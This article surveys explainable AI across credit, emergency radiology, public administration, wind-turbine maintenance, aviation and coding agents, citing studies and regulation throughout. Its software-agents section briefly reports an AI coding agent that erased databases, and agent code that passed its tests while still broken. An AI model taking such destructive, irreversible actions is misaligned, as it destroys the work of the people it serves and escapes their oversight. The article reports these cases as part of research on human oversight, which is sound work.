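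In August 2026 the researchers revised their paper and reported that the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so the argument for the number is weaker than it first looks. They also dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task. SmarterArticles concludes from both versions that explanations help or harm depending on whether the reader can check them, which fits the evidence on sources.

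Showing people how certain an AI is has problems too. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores gave people a better sense of when to trust the AI but didn't make their decisions more accurate. From a score of 70 percent, the officer can tell that three in ten recommendations like this one are wrong, but not which three. In Rollwagen's study, the system drew a shaded band around its forecasts, wider where they were less certain, but hospital staff did poorly when asked to name the days with the most or least uncertainty. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of seven.

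A figure could still help decide which files get the officer's ten minutes. The officer doesn't need to interpret it for that purpose, because the software can put the uncertain cases at the top of the queue.

### Faults that people want to find, and those they would rather not see

Explanations have also helped when they revealed a specific fault. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its predictions, even though following them would have been more profitable.

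*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar benefit in an experiment where 48 people made parole decisions. The explanations came from a random number generator rather than a model, so the experiment shows how people respond to warnings of bias, but not whether software can produce correct ones.

These results are encouraging for the applicant with the wrong postcode, because an officer who sees that the address decided the case may well object. But Chan also found that people avoid such knowledge when it costs them money. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that they didn't want to know about the discrimination. In a second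 experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and would have improved their decisions.

Incentives can also help the overseer. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and were more accurate. They also admitted more often that they didn't know, though still far less often than people without AI. The lender's officers have a reason to leave the explanation closed if their bonus depends on repaid loans, but a bonus for catching planted errors would give them a reason to open it and check.

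## What has to be explained in credit, medicine, public decisions and technical operations

Suppose a model outputs a probability of 19 percent, and its users act on anything above 12 percent. The number could be a borrower's risk of default, the chance that a head scan shows bleeding, or the chance that a wind turbine's brake pad is about to fail. These users differ in how much time they have, what they will do next and what happens if they get it wrong.

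| Field | Who needs the explanation | Time to use it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Refused applicant, loan officer, supervisor | Minutes for the officer, weeks for the applicant | An unpaid loan, or a refusal of someone who would have repaid |
| Emergency radiology | Radiologist | Minutes | A missed bleed, or unnecessary treatment |
| Public decisions | The person affected, and later a court | Weeks or months | A lost job, benefit or licence |
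| Wind farms | Engineers who decide whether to send technicians | Usually days | Downtime, or an expensive and dangerous climb |
| Aviation | Pilots and air traffic controllers | Seconds | A collision |
| Software agents | The developer in charge | Seconds during the work, longer afterwards | Deleted data, or faulty code in a live product |

### Does the field matter, or only the purpose?

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 explainability experts to each imagine one of five AI systems, used for personal investment, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. The experts considered up to six purposes an explanation could serve, such as deciding a case or auditing the model. For each purpose, they rated the importance of twelve properties of an explanation from 1 to 5. Another 32 people, online workers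 who owned financial assets, did the same for the investment system.

The experts' ratings of the properties changed with the purpose (p = 0.038) but not significantly with the application. These are the averages for both groups together:

| Property | Deciding a case | Learning about the domain | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how certain the model is | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| Faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
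| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Stable across similar cases | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |

For deciding a case, stated uncertainty ranked first of the twelve properties, and ease of understanding ranked higher than it did overall. For learning about a domain, stability and faithfulness came first. Faithfulness scored almost the same for both purposes, however, and ease of understanding scored slightly higher for learning. When people only had to decide a case, they were clearly willing to give up stability and, above all, completeness. For example, an engineer needs an account of the whole model to learn what wears out brake pads, but not to decide whether to inspect one turbine today.

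Participants also wanted explanations to state their limits, and on average rated this property above 4 for every purpose. Liao and colleagues point out that few methods provide this.

The survey's finding of no difference between applications is weak evidence that fields don't matter. With 35 experts and five applications, only about seven people rated each one, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. It also collected opinions, and people's preferences have been a poor guide to which explanations help them. The experts also had no patient waiting or regulator to answer to when they responded, and fields matter largely because their deadlines and legal duties differ so much.

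### Credit: the true reasons, briefly

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions reminds its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that citing "internal standards" or a failing score isn't enough.

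The reasons a US lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe factors it scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, as with the CFPB's example of the age of a car. If a lender's model rejected someone because of their postcode, the lender would have to name the postcode. A letter citing debt and a short time in the job instead would break the rule, even if those reasons sounded plausible. This standard of faithfulness is clearer than any in EU law.

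It does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A letter that gives only "postcode" as the reason might therefore comply, even though the applicant would not learn how much the postcode mattered.

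Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons count as principal. For systems that award points, the commentary accepts two methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who only just passed or the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the shortfalls are in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
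|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 36 (6) | 49 (19) |
| Existing debt | 25 | 33 (8) | 37 (12) |
| Time in job | 15 | 20 (5) | 24 (9) |
| Postcode | 10 | 26 (16) | 27 (17) |

If the letter gives two reasons, the first method selects postcode and debt, while the second selects income and postcode. Both letters are lawful. For a simple points system, the second method gives the same ranking as SHAP with all applicants as the background data, so the choice of baseline matters here too. A model made of several hundred trees has no points to compare. The commentary allows any other method with "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

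The CFPB used to offer more help with this, through two circulars on AI and refusal notices issued in 2022 and 2023. In the later one, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders against ticking reasons on its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately and specifically identify why they had refused. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the bureau said that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that guidance was generally not binding anyway. It raised no specific objection to the two circulars and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

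Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the regulation and its commentary. But the likelihood that a federal agency will enforce it has changed, and so has what an applicant can do with the reasons. According to CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in April 2026 and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning rules that disadvantage one group more than others without any intent to discriminate. A US applicant may now learn that their postcode decided the case and find it harder to challenge the decision under this law.

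The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for AI in 2026. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework doesn't address loan refusals without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Seeing the data would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments more than four well-chosen reasons would. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s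 AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumers have had new rights when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive lets them ask for a clear explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also request human intervention, express their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

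The right that the EU's top court upheld for CK covers only fully automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had read that condition broadly, so that a score counts as a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The directive's word "involves" means that borrowers don't need that argument, and that a lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve each refusal.

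Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls its models. In Canada, the federal regulator's Guideline E-23 on model risk takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers models from design to retirement and calls for stricter controls on riskier ones. In July 2026, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. Explaining individual refusals is only a small part of that proof, because a bank also has to document the data, the tests and the known limits.

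It's doubtful how much of this complex models can provide. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks), notes that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs much better and the bank has adequate safeguards. This is reasonable for a supervisor, because safeguards such as limits on a model's use can contain losses across thousands of loans. But it doesn't help a refused applicant, who doesn't benefit from the model being right about other people.

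### A radiologist with a flagged scan

Gaube and colleagues consider an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the scan and quickly decides what to do. A missed bleed may mean treatment comes too late, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure.

A radiologist can check a spot that a model has marked on a scan by looking at it, usually without knowing how the model arrived at it. A loan officer can't check a prediction this way, because an application doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. But if the model also produces a saliency map, which is meant to show what influenced its output, the radiologist has no means of checking whether the map is right.

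The radiologist also needs to know how often such flags are right, which depends on the hospital as well as the tool. Suppose the tool flags 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scans.

| Out of 1,000 scans | Emergency department, 10% have a bleed | Outpatient clinic, 2% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
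| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |

The same flag deserves much more suspicion in the clinic, and a heat map would not show this. Highlighting also doesn't help with the ten bleeds that the tool missed in the emergency department, because the tool did not flag them. To catch those, the radiologist has to know what kinds of bleed the tool tends to overlook. If the software also moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, the scans with missed bleeds wait longest.

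In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explanation methods can't yet reassure a doctor about an AI tool's output for an individual patient. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not how, so the doctor assumes that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. They recommended thoroughly testing the tool's accuracy on patients like those it will serve, but still considered explanations useful for finding faults and auditing systems.

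Medicine has a precedent for this. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century with good evidence that it worked but without knowing how.

A 2026 reply in the journal *Minds and Machines* argues that outcomes favour explainability. This is the right way to challenge Ghassemi, because patients benefit from what the doctor and the tool achieve together, which depends on more than the tool's accuracy. Even in the emergency department above, a third of the flags are wrong, and the radiologist can't learn from validation which ones they are. Validation can also miss the model's flaws. The model that relied on the hospital's name would perform very well in tests at that hospital, whereas an explanation might quickly reveal the problem.

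If explanations are judged by outcomes, somebody has to measure outcomes with and without them. Haag found that explanations hardly improved accuracy, though mostly in simplified tasks. So for the radiologist reading the scan, the evidence supports Ghassemi's position: local accuracy figures, a list of known weaknesses and a mark to check are more useful than an account of the model's reasoning. The case for explainability is stronger for the people who oversee the tool's use. In Gaube's example, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, and a committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. They have days or weeks to work, and they need to find out why the tool fails on, say, patients who have had brain surgery.

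US law divides medical software along similar lines. Since 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. In these cases, an explanation partly replaces official scrutiny. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The maker of a tool that triages head scans has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration however well the tool's output is explained, and the agency's rules for such software require performance test results. In the EU, the AI Act's requirement for interpretable output won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

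### Public decisions: reasons that a court can review

A bank may choose its customers within limits, but a public authority has to be able to justify what it does to people, and someone outside the authority must be able to check the justification. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. In the US, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that courts should judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it later with better ones. A post-hoc explanation may therefore come too late if the agency first computes it after somebody sues.

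The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results. The district used the scores in deciding whose contracts to end. Teachers received their scores but couldn't check them, because SAS treated the formulas as trade secrets. When they sued, their expert got more access than any teacher had but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

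The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't correct an individual teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its formula secret, but reasoned that a public employer that can't give people a fair process while using a secret formula has to stop using it that way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

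The teachers needed their own data, the calculation and a way to rerun it. A list of feature scores would not have been enough. The access they needed is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for loan applicants, but the reason is different. The applicant wants to find the error that led to a refusal, while a teacher facing dismissal can object simply because nobody outside the company can look for one.

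Public decisions also need a reason independent of the model. A benefits office may use a risk score to choose which claims to examine, but it can't justify stopping a payment by citing a score of 19 percent, because about four in five people with that score have done nothing wrong. The office has to find a fact, such as undeclared income, and a rule that makes the fact decisive. Górski's objection that a technical explanation isn't a legal justification is debatable for a private lender but plainly right for public decisions.

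### Wind turbines: whether to send someone up

In technical operations, nobody has to justify anything to the turbine. The people in charge want to know when to step in.

In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a system they were building with ScottishPower Renewables to predict when a turbine's brake pads will fail. The model uses about 1,400 features, such as temperatures and vibration readings. Analysts in a monitoring team spot an alert and write a summary. An operations team then decides what to do and, if the risk is high enough, tells staff at the wind farm, who investigate.

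Zytek and colleagues were trying out five kinds of display. One shows SHAP scores for the alert, and another shows similar past readings and their outcomes. A third compares the turbine with itself at different times, so that an engineer can see what changed between a normal reading and an alert. The other two cover the model as a whole and individual features, because users also want to understand broad trends and make long-term improvements. Users within this one company therefore want to understand both single alerts and broad trends, two purposes that were separate in Liao's survey.

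The comparison over time is probably the most useful for a quick decision, since an engineer can check a rise in temperature against the sensor's own records. But it needs careful wording. In Zytek and colleagues' example, the summary attributes the predicted failure to a rise in brake caliper temperature, while the scores show only that the temperature moved the prediction. An engineer could read the summary as a diagnosis of the brake, even though a faulty sensor would move the prediction in the same way.

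It is hard to find out whether the displays improve decisions, because only about one brake pad fails per month across all the turbines. Zytek and colleagues planned to collect data for one to three months. Even if the displays changed nothing, a three-month period would have one failure or none about one time in five, compared with an average of three. They therefore leaned towards counting the share of alerts that the operations team investigates further. This is practical, but it measures how persuasive the alerts are, and the share would rise just as much if the displays made false alarms more convincing. To measure decision quality, the company would have to record what technicians found when they inspected the turbines, and inspect a few turbines after alerts that the team had dismissed.

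### Aviation: when there is no time for reasons

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the planes would be nearest to each other. The pilots are supposed to react within about five seconds. TCAS shows the other aircraft on a display but doesn't give reasons for its instruction. It follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, so it isn't the kind of model that XAI is about, but it does show what people need from an automated adviser when they have only seconds to respond.

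In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the airliner's crew to descend, while the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb. They followed the controller. The cargo jet's pilots also descended, as their own TCAS instructed, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. A better explanation from TCAS would hardly have helped in those seconds. The airliner's crew lacked a clear rule about which instruction to follow. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise.

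A pilot with five seconds to act may have time for only one word of explanation, so the rest has to come earlier, in training and certification, or later, when investigators reconstruct what happened. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those for people operating the system, which should give the right amount of detail at the right time.

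### Software agents: what can't be undone

Developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents that plan, write code and run commands by themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used such agents every day. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so their habits may not be typical. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the results.

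The agents' code was difficult to check, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on tests is understandable, but they also cite research on agents' code that passed its tests and was still broken. A passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it covers, so developers who rely on tests need to know what the agent left untested.

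An explanation at the end also comes too late for some errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. Before such a step, the developer needs to know what the agent is about to do and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an interruption takes one minute of the developer's time. If a bad edit takes ten minutes to reverse, the agent should ask first only when the chance of a mistake is above one in ten. If recovering a database deleted without a backup takes two working days, or 960 minutes, the agent should ask even when the chance of a mistake is only one in 900.

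Developers have no sector rule on what an agent has to explain, and ordinary programming isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Companies decide for themselves when an agent has to stop.

### One output, six explanations

Here is the same output, 19 percent against a threshold of 12, written for each reader. The details are invented.

| What the model predicts | What the reader should get |
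|---|---|
| A borrower will default | "We refused the loan because our model put your risk of default at 19 percent and our limit is 12. The main reason was your postcode. With a different postcode, the figure would have been 8 percent. The data we used is attached. You can correct it, and you can ask a member of staff to review the decision." |
| A head scan shows a bleed | "Possible bleed, marked on image 14. Of the scans at this hospital with a similar score, one in five showed a bleed. This tool often misses small bleeds near the base of the skull." |
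| A benefit claim contains an error | "We are checking your claim because your employer reported €400 more for March than you did. A computer model selected the claim for checking and did not decide it. You can see both figures, correct them and appeal." |
| A brake pad will fail within a month | "Turbine 50: 19 percent risk. The caliper has run eight degrees hotter since Monday, and the neighbouring turbines have not. Two of ten similar cases ended in failure. The wind is low enough for a climb on Thursday." |
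| Two aircraft will come too close | "Conflict in 90 seconds. Turn the northern aircraft left." |
| A command will destroy data | "Paused before deleting the customer table. The last backup is nine days old, and no test covers this step. Continue?" |

Only the borrower's letter explains at length why the model produced its number. A refused applicant has no other way to examine a forecast about their own future, and US and EU law recognise this in different ways. The radiologist and the turbine engineer get something to inspect, along with a record of how often the model has been right. The controller and the developer don't see the 19 percent. Someone decided in advance what should happen above the threshold, and the people who approve the system need a careful explanation of that decision instead.

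## Why organisations in the same field need different explanations

Suppose the lender with the postcode problem is a bank. It built its own model, keeps the loan records used to train it, and has a separate team that tests its models. Another lender, a firm with twelve employees, makes smaller loans. It sends each applicant's details to a supplier, receives a risk of default and two short reasons, and decides within a minute. Both lend to consumers under the same laws, but their staff have different questions about the models they use.

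| Who asks | At the bank | At the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model do badly on the self-employed? | Which details do we send, and what comes back? |
| Validator | Is it sound to rely on the postcode? | Nobody has this job, but someone should ask whether the score works for our customers. |
| Front-line staff | Is this refusal sound, and what can I check in ten minutes? | Which part of the decision is ours, and who can correct the rest? |
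| Manager | When officers overrule the model, are they right? | What happens to our lending if the supplier changes the score? |
| Auditor | Can the bank reproduce a refusal from last March? | Does the contract give us the records for last March? |
| Customer | Why did you refuse me, and what can I change or dispute? | The same, and which company holds the wrong data about me? |

The bank's questions are fairly typical. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about twenty data scientists at technology and financial companies that did not yet use explanation tools. The data scientists wanted to know why a model failed on certain inputs, and one wondered whether five features would work as well as sixty. Financial companies also had to audit every model internally, and wanted to check whether a small change to the input caused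 a suspiciously large change in the output. The small firm can't easily do any of this with a model it has never seen.

### Who holds the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Several companies may control the models, data sources, business rules and people behind one decision. A company that connects its software to an AI service often records the inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, its settings or the thresholds that shaped the result.

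Suppose the small firm refuses someone in March, and the person complains in June. The firm's log contains the application, a risk of 27 percent and two reasons. The firm resends the same application to the supplier and gets 21 percent. The supplier may have replaced its model in April, or its data on the applicant may have changed. The firm can't tell which, so it can't explain the March refusal.

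Because the bank owns its model, it has the chance to keep good evidence. It could reload the March version and run the file again, provided that somebody kept both. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, reports that practitioners struggle to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly.

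The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds a company that buys an AI system primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation for the person affected, even if the supplier doesn't provide information about it. According to the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the company should also make sure that the supplier trains the company's staff well enough to use the system and explain its results. This is fair to the applicant, who didn't choose the supplier, but hard on a firm with twelve employees, which probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

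Trade secrets also affect the two lenders differently. When the ICO consulted industry in 2019, companies worried that detailed explanations could reveal commercially sensitive material or let people game the system, according to a summary on the Open Legal Blog Archive (2019). The bank can keep its model secret from competitors and still show everything to its own officers and validators. At the small firm, the secret belongs to the supplier and is kept from the firm's own staff. The EU has a procedure for letting an authority or a court examine trade secrets, but it doesn't help an employee who has to answer a complaint the same day.

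The ICO suggests that a buyer may need a second model alongside a system that can't produce its own explanations. The small firm could fit a readable model to a few thousand of the supplier's scores and use it to write its letters to applicants. But that model would use only the details that the firm sends to the supplier. If the supplier adds missed payments from another database, the readable model would attribute their effect to details that correlate with them, perhaps age or postcode, and the firm would unknowingly give applicants a false reason.

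Rerunning the model with another postcode, which works well at the bank, may also fail here. The supplier probably uses the address to find the applicant's records, so it might find none with a different postcode. The new score would then reflect the missing history as well as the new district. The firm needs the supplier to run the test, changing the postcode after it has found the records.

Even the simplest check, comparing predictions with what happened, is much harder for the small firm. Suppose it makes 60 loans a year to people with a predicted risk of about 11 percent. It should expect six or seven defaults, but could easily see anything from two to eleven by chance, a rate of 3 to 18 percent. If the bank makes 20,000 such loans, its default rate would rarely fall outside 10.6 to 11.4 percent by chance. The bank can therefore find a small error in its model within a year, while the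 firm could miss a large one for several years. The supplier could pool results from all its customers, but the model might be accurate on average and still fit this firm's borrowers poorly.

### Skill, time and the cost of an error

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, including executives, developers and regulators. The researchers asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the order. Interviewees generally saw accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and ease of understanding as what determined whether anyone would use a system. Their reasons are more informative than the ranking, because the sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

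One interviewee showed SHAP plots to a business team and found that nobody understood them. The team was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a simpler model. The interviewee translated the plots by hand, labelling each feature's effect "linear", "inverse" or "complex". A bank with data scientists has the staff for this kind of translation. Another interviewee used a language model to reword SHAP scores, and a third stressed that someone has to keep checking the results by hand. The small firm could easily buy the rewording but has nobody to check the results.

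Organisations also differ in when people read an explanation and how long they have to read it. Developers told Evite and colleagues that they could start a job in the evening and collect the results the next morning, whereas an interviewee expected customer service staff to ignore a tool that took an hour. The bank's officer has ten minutes with the explanation before deciding. At the small firm, nobody reads it before the decision, because the software decides in a minute. The first reader is whoever answers the complaint, perhaps months later and with the customer on the phone. The firm should therefore spend its money on storing and retrieving explanations, and it doesn't need an elaborate screen for the moment of decision.

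The two lenders also tolerate different amounts of risk. If a lender earns *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *ℓ* on one that isn't, it makes money on average when the risk of default *p* satisfies

$$p<\frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a good loan and loses €7,300 on a bad one, so it accepts a default risk of up to 12 percent. The small firm lends less at higher interest, earning €300 on a good loan and losing €900 on a bad one, so it can accept a risk of up to 25 percent. If an applicant has a 19 percent risk, the bank refuses the loan and the firm grants it. The bank has to explain why it refused. The firm's customer is more likely to ask why the loan is so expensive, and explaining the risk score only partly answers that, because the firm itself set the price and the limit.

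Neither calculation includes the borrower's losses. A person whom the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow from the small firm at a higher price, and a person who can't repay the small firm is left with arrears and a damaged credit record. If the supplier charges per score, it loses nothing in either case. Unless the contract makes it share the cost of errors, its main reason to explain them is the risk of losing a customer, which matters less when the customer is small.

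Tolerance for risk also depends on what people expect from supervisors. Two of Evite's interviewees believed that European banking supervisors rule out neural networks and complex boosted models for decisions. A bank that shared this view would never have to work out how to explain a model with several hundred trees. An interviewee in Asia described a bank that used an opaque model with unusual data, such as cash machine visits and app logins, and expanded its credit card base by 40 percent. Another interviewee said that supervisors there rarely asked how a model worked.

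### What people gain by not looking

People don't always want to see the explanations available to them. The best evidence of this is Chan's experiment with lending decisions, in which people whose pay depended on repayment avoided explanations that could reveal bias.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to consider pairs of unemployed applicants for $10,000 loans from a real US lender. An AI had put one applicant's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the applicant it rated safer, or override it and approve both loans.

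*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, a study plan registered by Chan (2025), divided participants equally between a fixed bonus of $0.50 and a bonus of $1.00 if the loan was repaid. It also varied what participants knew about the explanation beforehand. Some got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others got a hint that it might use demographic ones. One version replaced the applicants' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

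Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants asked for the AI's prediction, but only about 45 percent asked for the explanation. Chan found that the repayment bonus increased avoidance of explanations by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 percent, according to a summary of the paper. The institute reports an increase of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness. The difference nearly disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender.

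When the explanations showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. This relative increase of 40.6 percent implies that the share rose from roughly 18 to 26 percent, so most participants who learned of the bias still didn't treat the applicants equally.

Other participants could punish those who had followed a biased recommendation for the sake of the bonus, and on average they took 13.3 percent of the person's earnings. The penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

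A second experiment removed the conflict with fairness. Participants predicted whether a loan labelled high-risk would be repaid, and could pay to learn whether the borrower's two-year gap in employment was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now disregard the label if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the price participants would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only after someone had explained this reasoning to them.

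The participants were playing loan officers for a dollar at most. Professionals have more money at stake, but they also have colleagues, supervisors and the law to worry about, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real lender. The bonus also explains only part of the avoidance. The increase of 8.8 points was a 19.5 percent rise, which implies that about 45 percent of participants with a fixed bonus also avoided the explanation. A lender that changed its bonuses but kept the explanation behind a button could still expect many officers not to open it.

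Records from a lender also suggest that incentives matter. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loan officers who decided on small-business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used more "soft" information that doesn't appear in the figures, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's. The study measured profit, so it can't show whether the officers treated applicants fairly or read any explanations.

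The bank can have people who don't gain from repayment, such as its validators, look for bias. At the small firm, only the owner can ask the supplier about bias, and the owner gains from every repaid loan. For such a firm, an outside auditor or a legal duty on the supplier would probably do more against bias than a better explanation.

### From engineers' tool to company procedure

Companies originally used explanations mostly for their own engineers. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people from some twenty organisations about how they used explanations. Engineers were the most common readers, and they used explanations to debug models before release. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight was for the people affected by the decisions.

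The interviewees' reasons for this were that explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, some were slow to compute, and some might reveal other people's data. One researcher said that executives had strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues noted that it sometimes became a formality. The loan officers' company judged its explanations by whether the scores added up to the output. The explanations passed, but this is a weak test because scores that add up can still mislead.

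That was six or seven years ago, and the procedures have changed since. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people who worked on explanations before 2022 mostly improvised. Since 2023, studies have more often found companies with explicit goals for explainability, formal requirements and internal audits. Companies in healthcare and finance now more often assign someone to design explanations with experts in the field. Designers and programme managers also take part, for instance by telling engineers about users' difficulties.

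The 161 studies are good evidence that companies have more procedures, but weaker evidence that their explanations are any better. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Practitioners still misread or distrusted the explanations they worked with, and those interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) said that judging an explanation's quality was one of their main difficulties.

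Some practitioners avoid part of the problem by using models that people can read directly, so they don't have to verify a separate explanation. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of 43 respondents used such models. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in industry, so the share among companies could be quite different. The bank could choose such a model itself, but the small firm would have to look for a supplier that uses one.

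### Methods for deciding what to explain

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed the most detailed public procedure. They began by asking members of the public and companies what they wanted from explanations. The answers depended on context, as ICO's *Project ExplAIn* (2019) reports, so the resulting guidance offers six types of explanation to choose from. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes them:

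- *rationale*, the reasons for the decision;
- *responsibility*, who runs the system and whom to ask for a human review;
- *data*, what information went into the decision and how;
- *fairness*, what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
- *safety and performance*, how accurate and reliable the system is;
- *impact*, what the system and its decisions may do to people.

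Each type of explanation can cover the outcome of one case or how the organisation built and runs the system. An organisation starts with rationale and responsibility, which the ICO's *Task 1* recommends prioritising in most cases. It then considers the setting and the possible harm, adds other types accordingly, and records its reasons. The ICO adds fairness, and possibly impact and data, for a hiring tool. For a system that looks for cancer in scans, it adds safety and performance.

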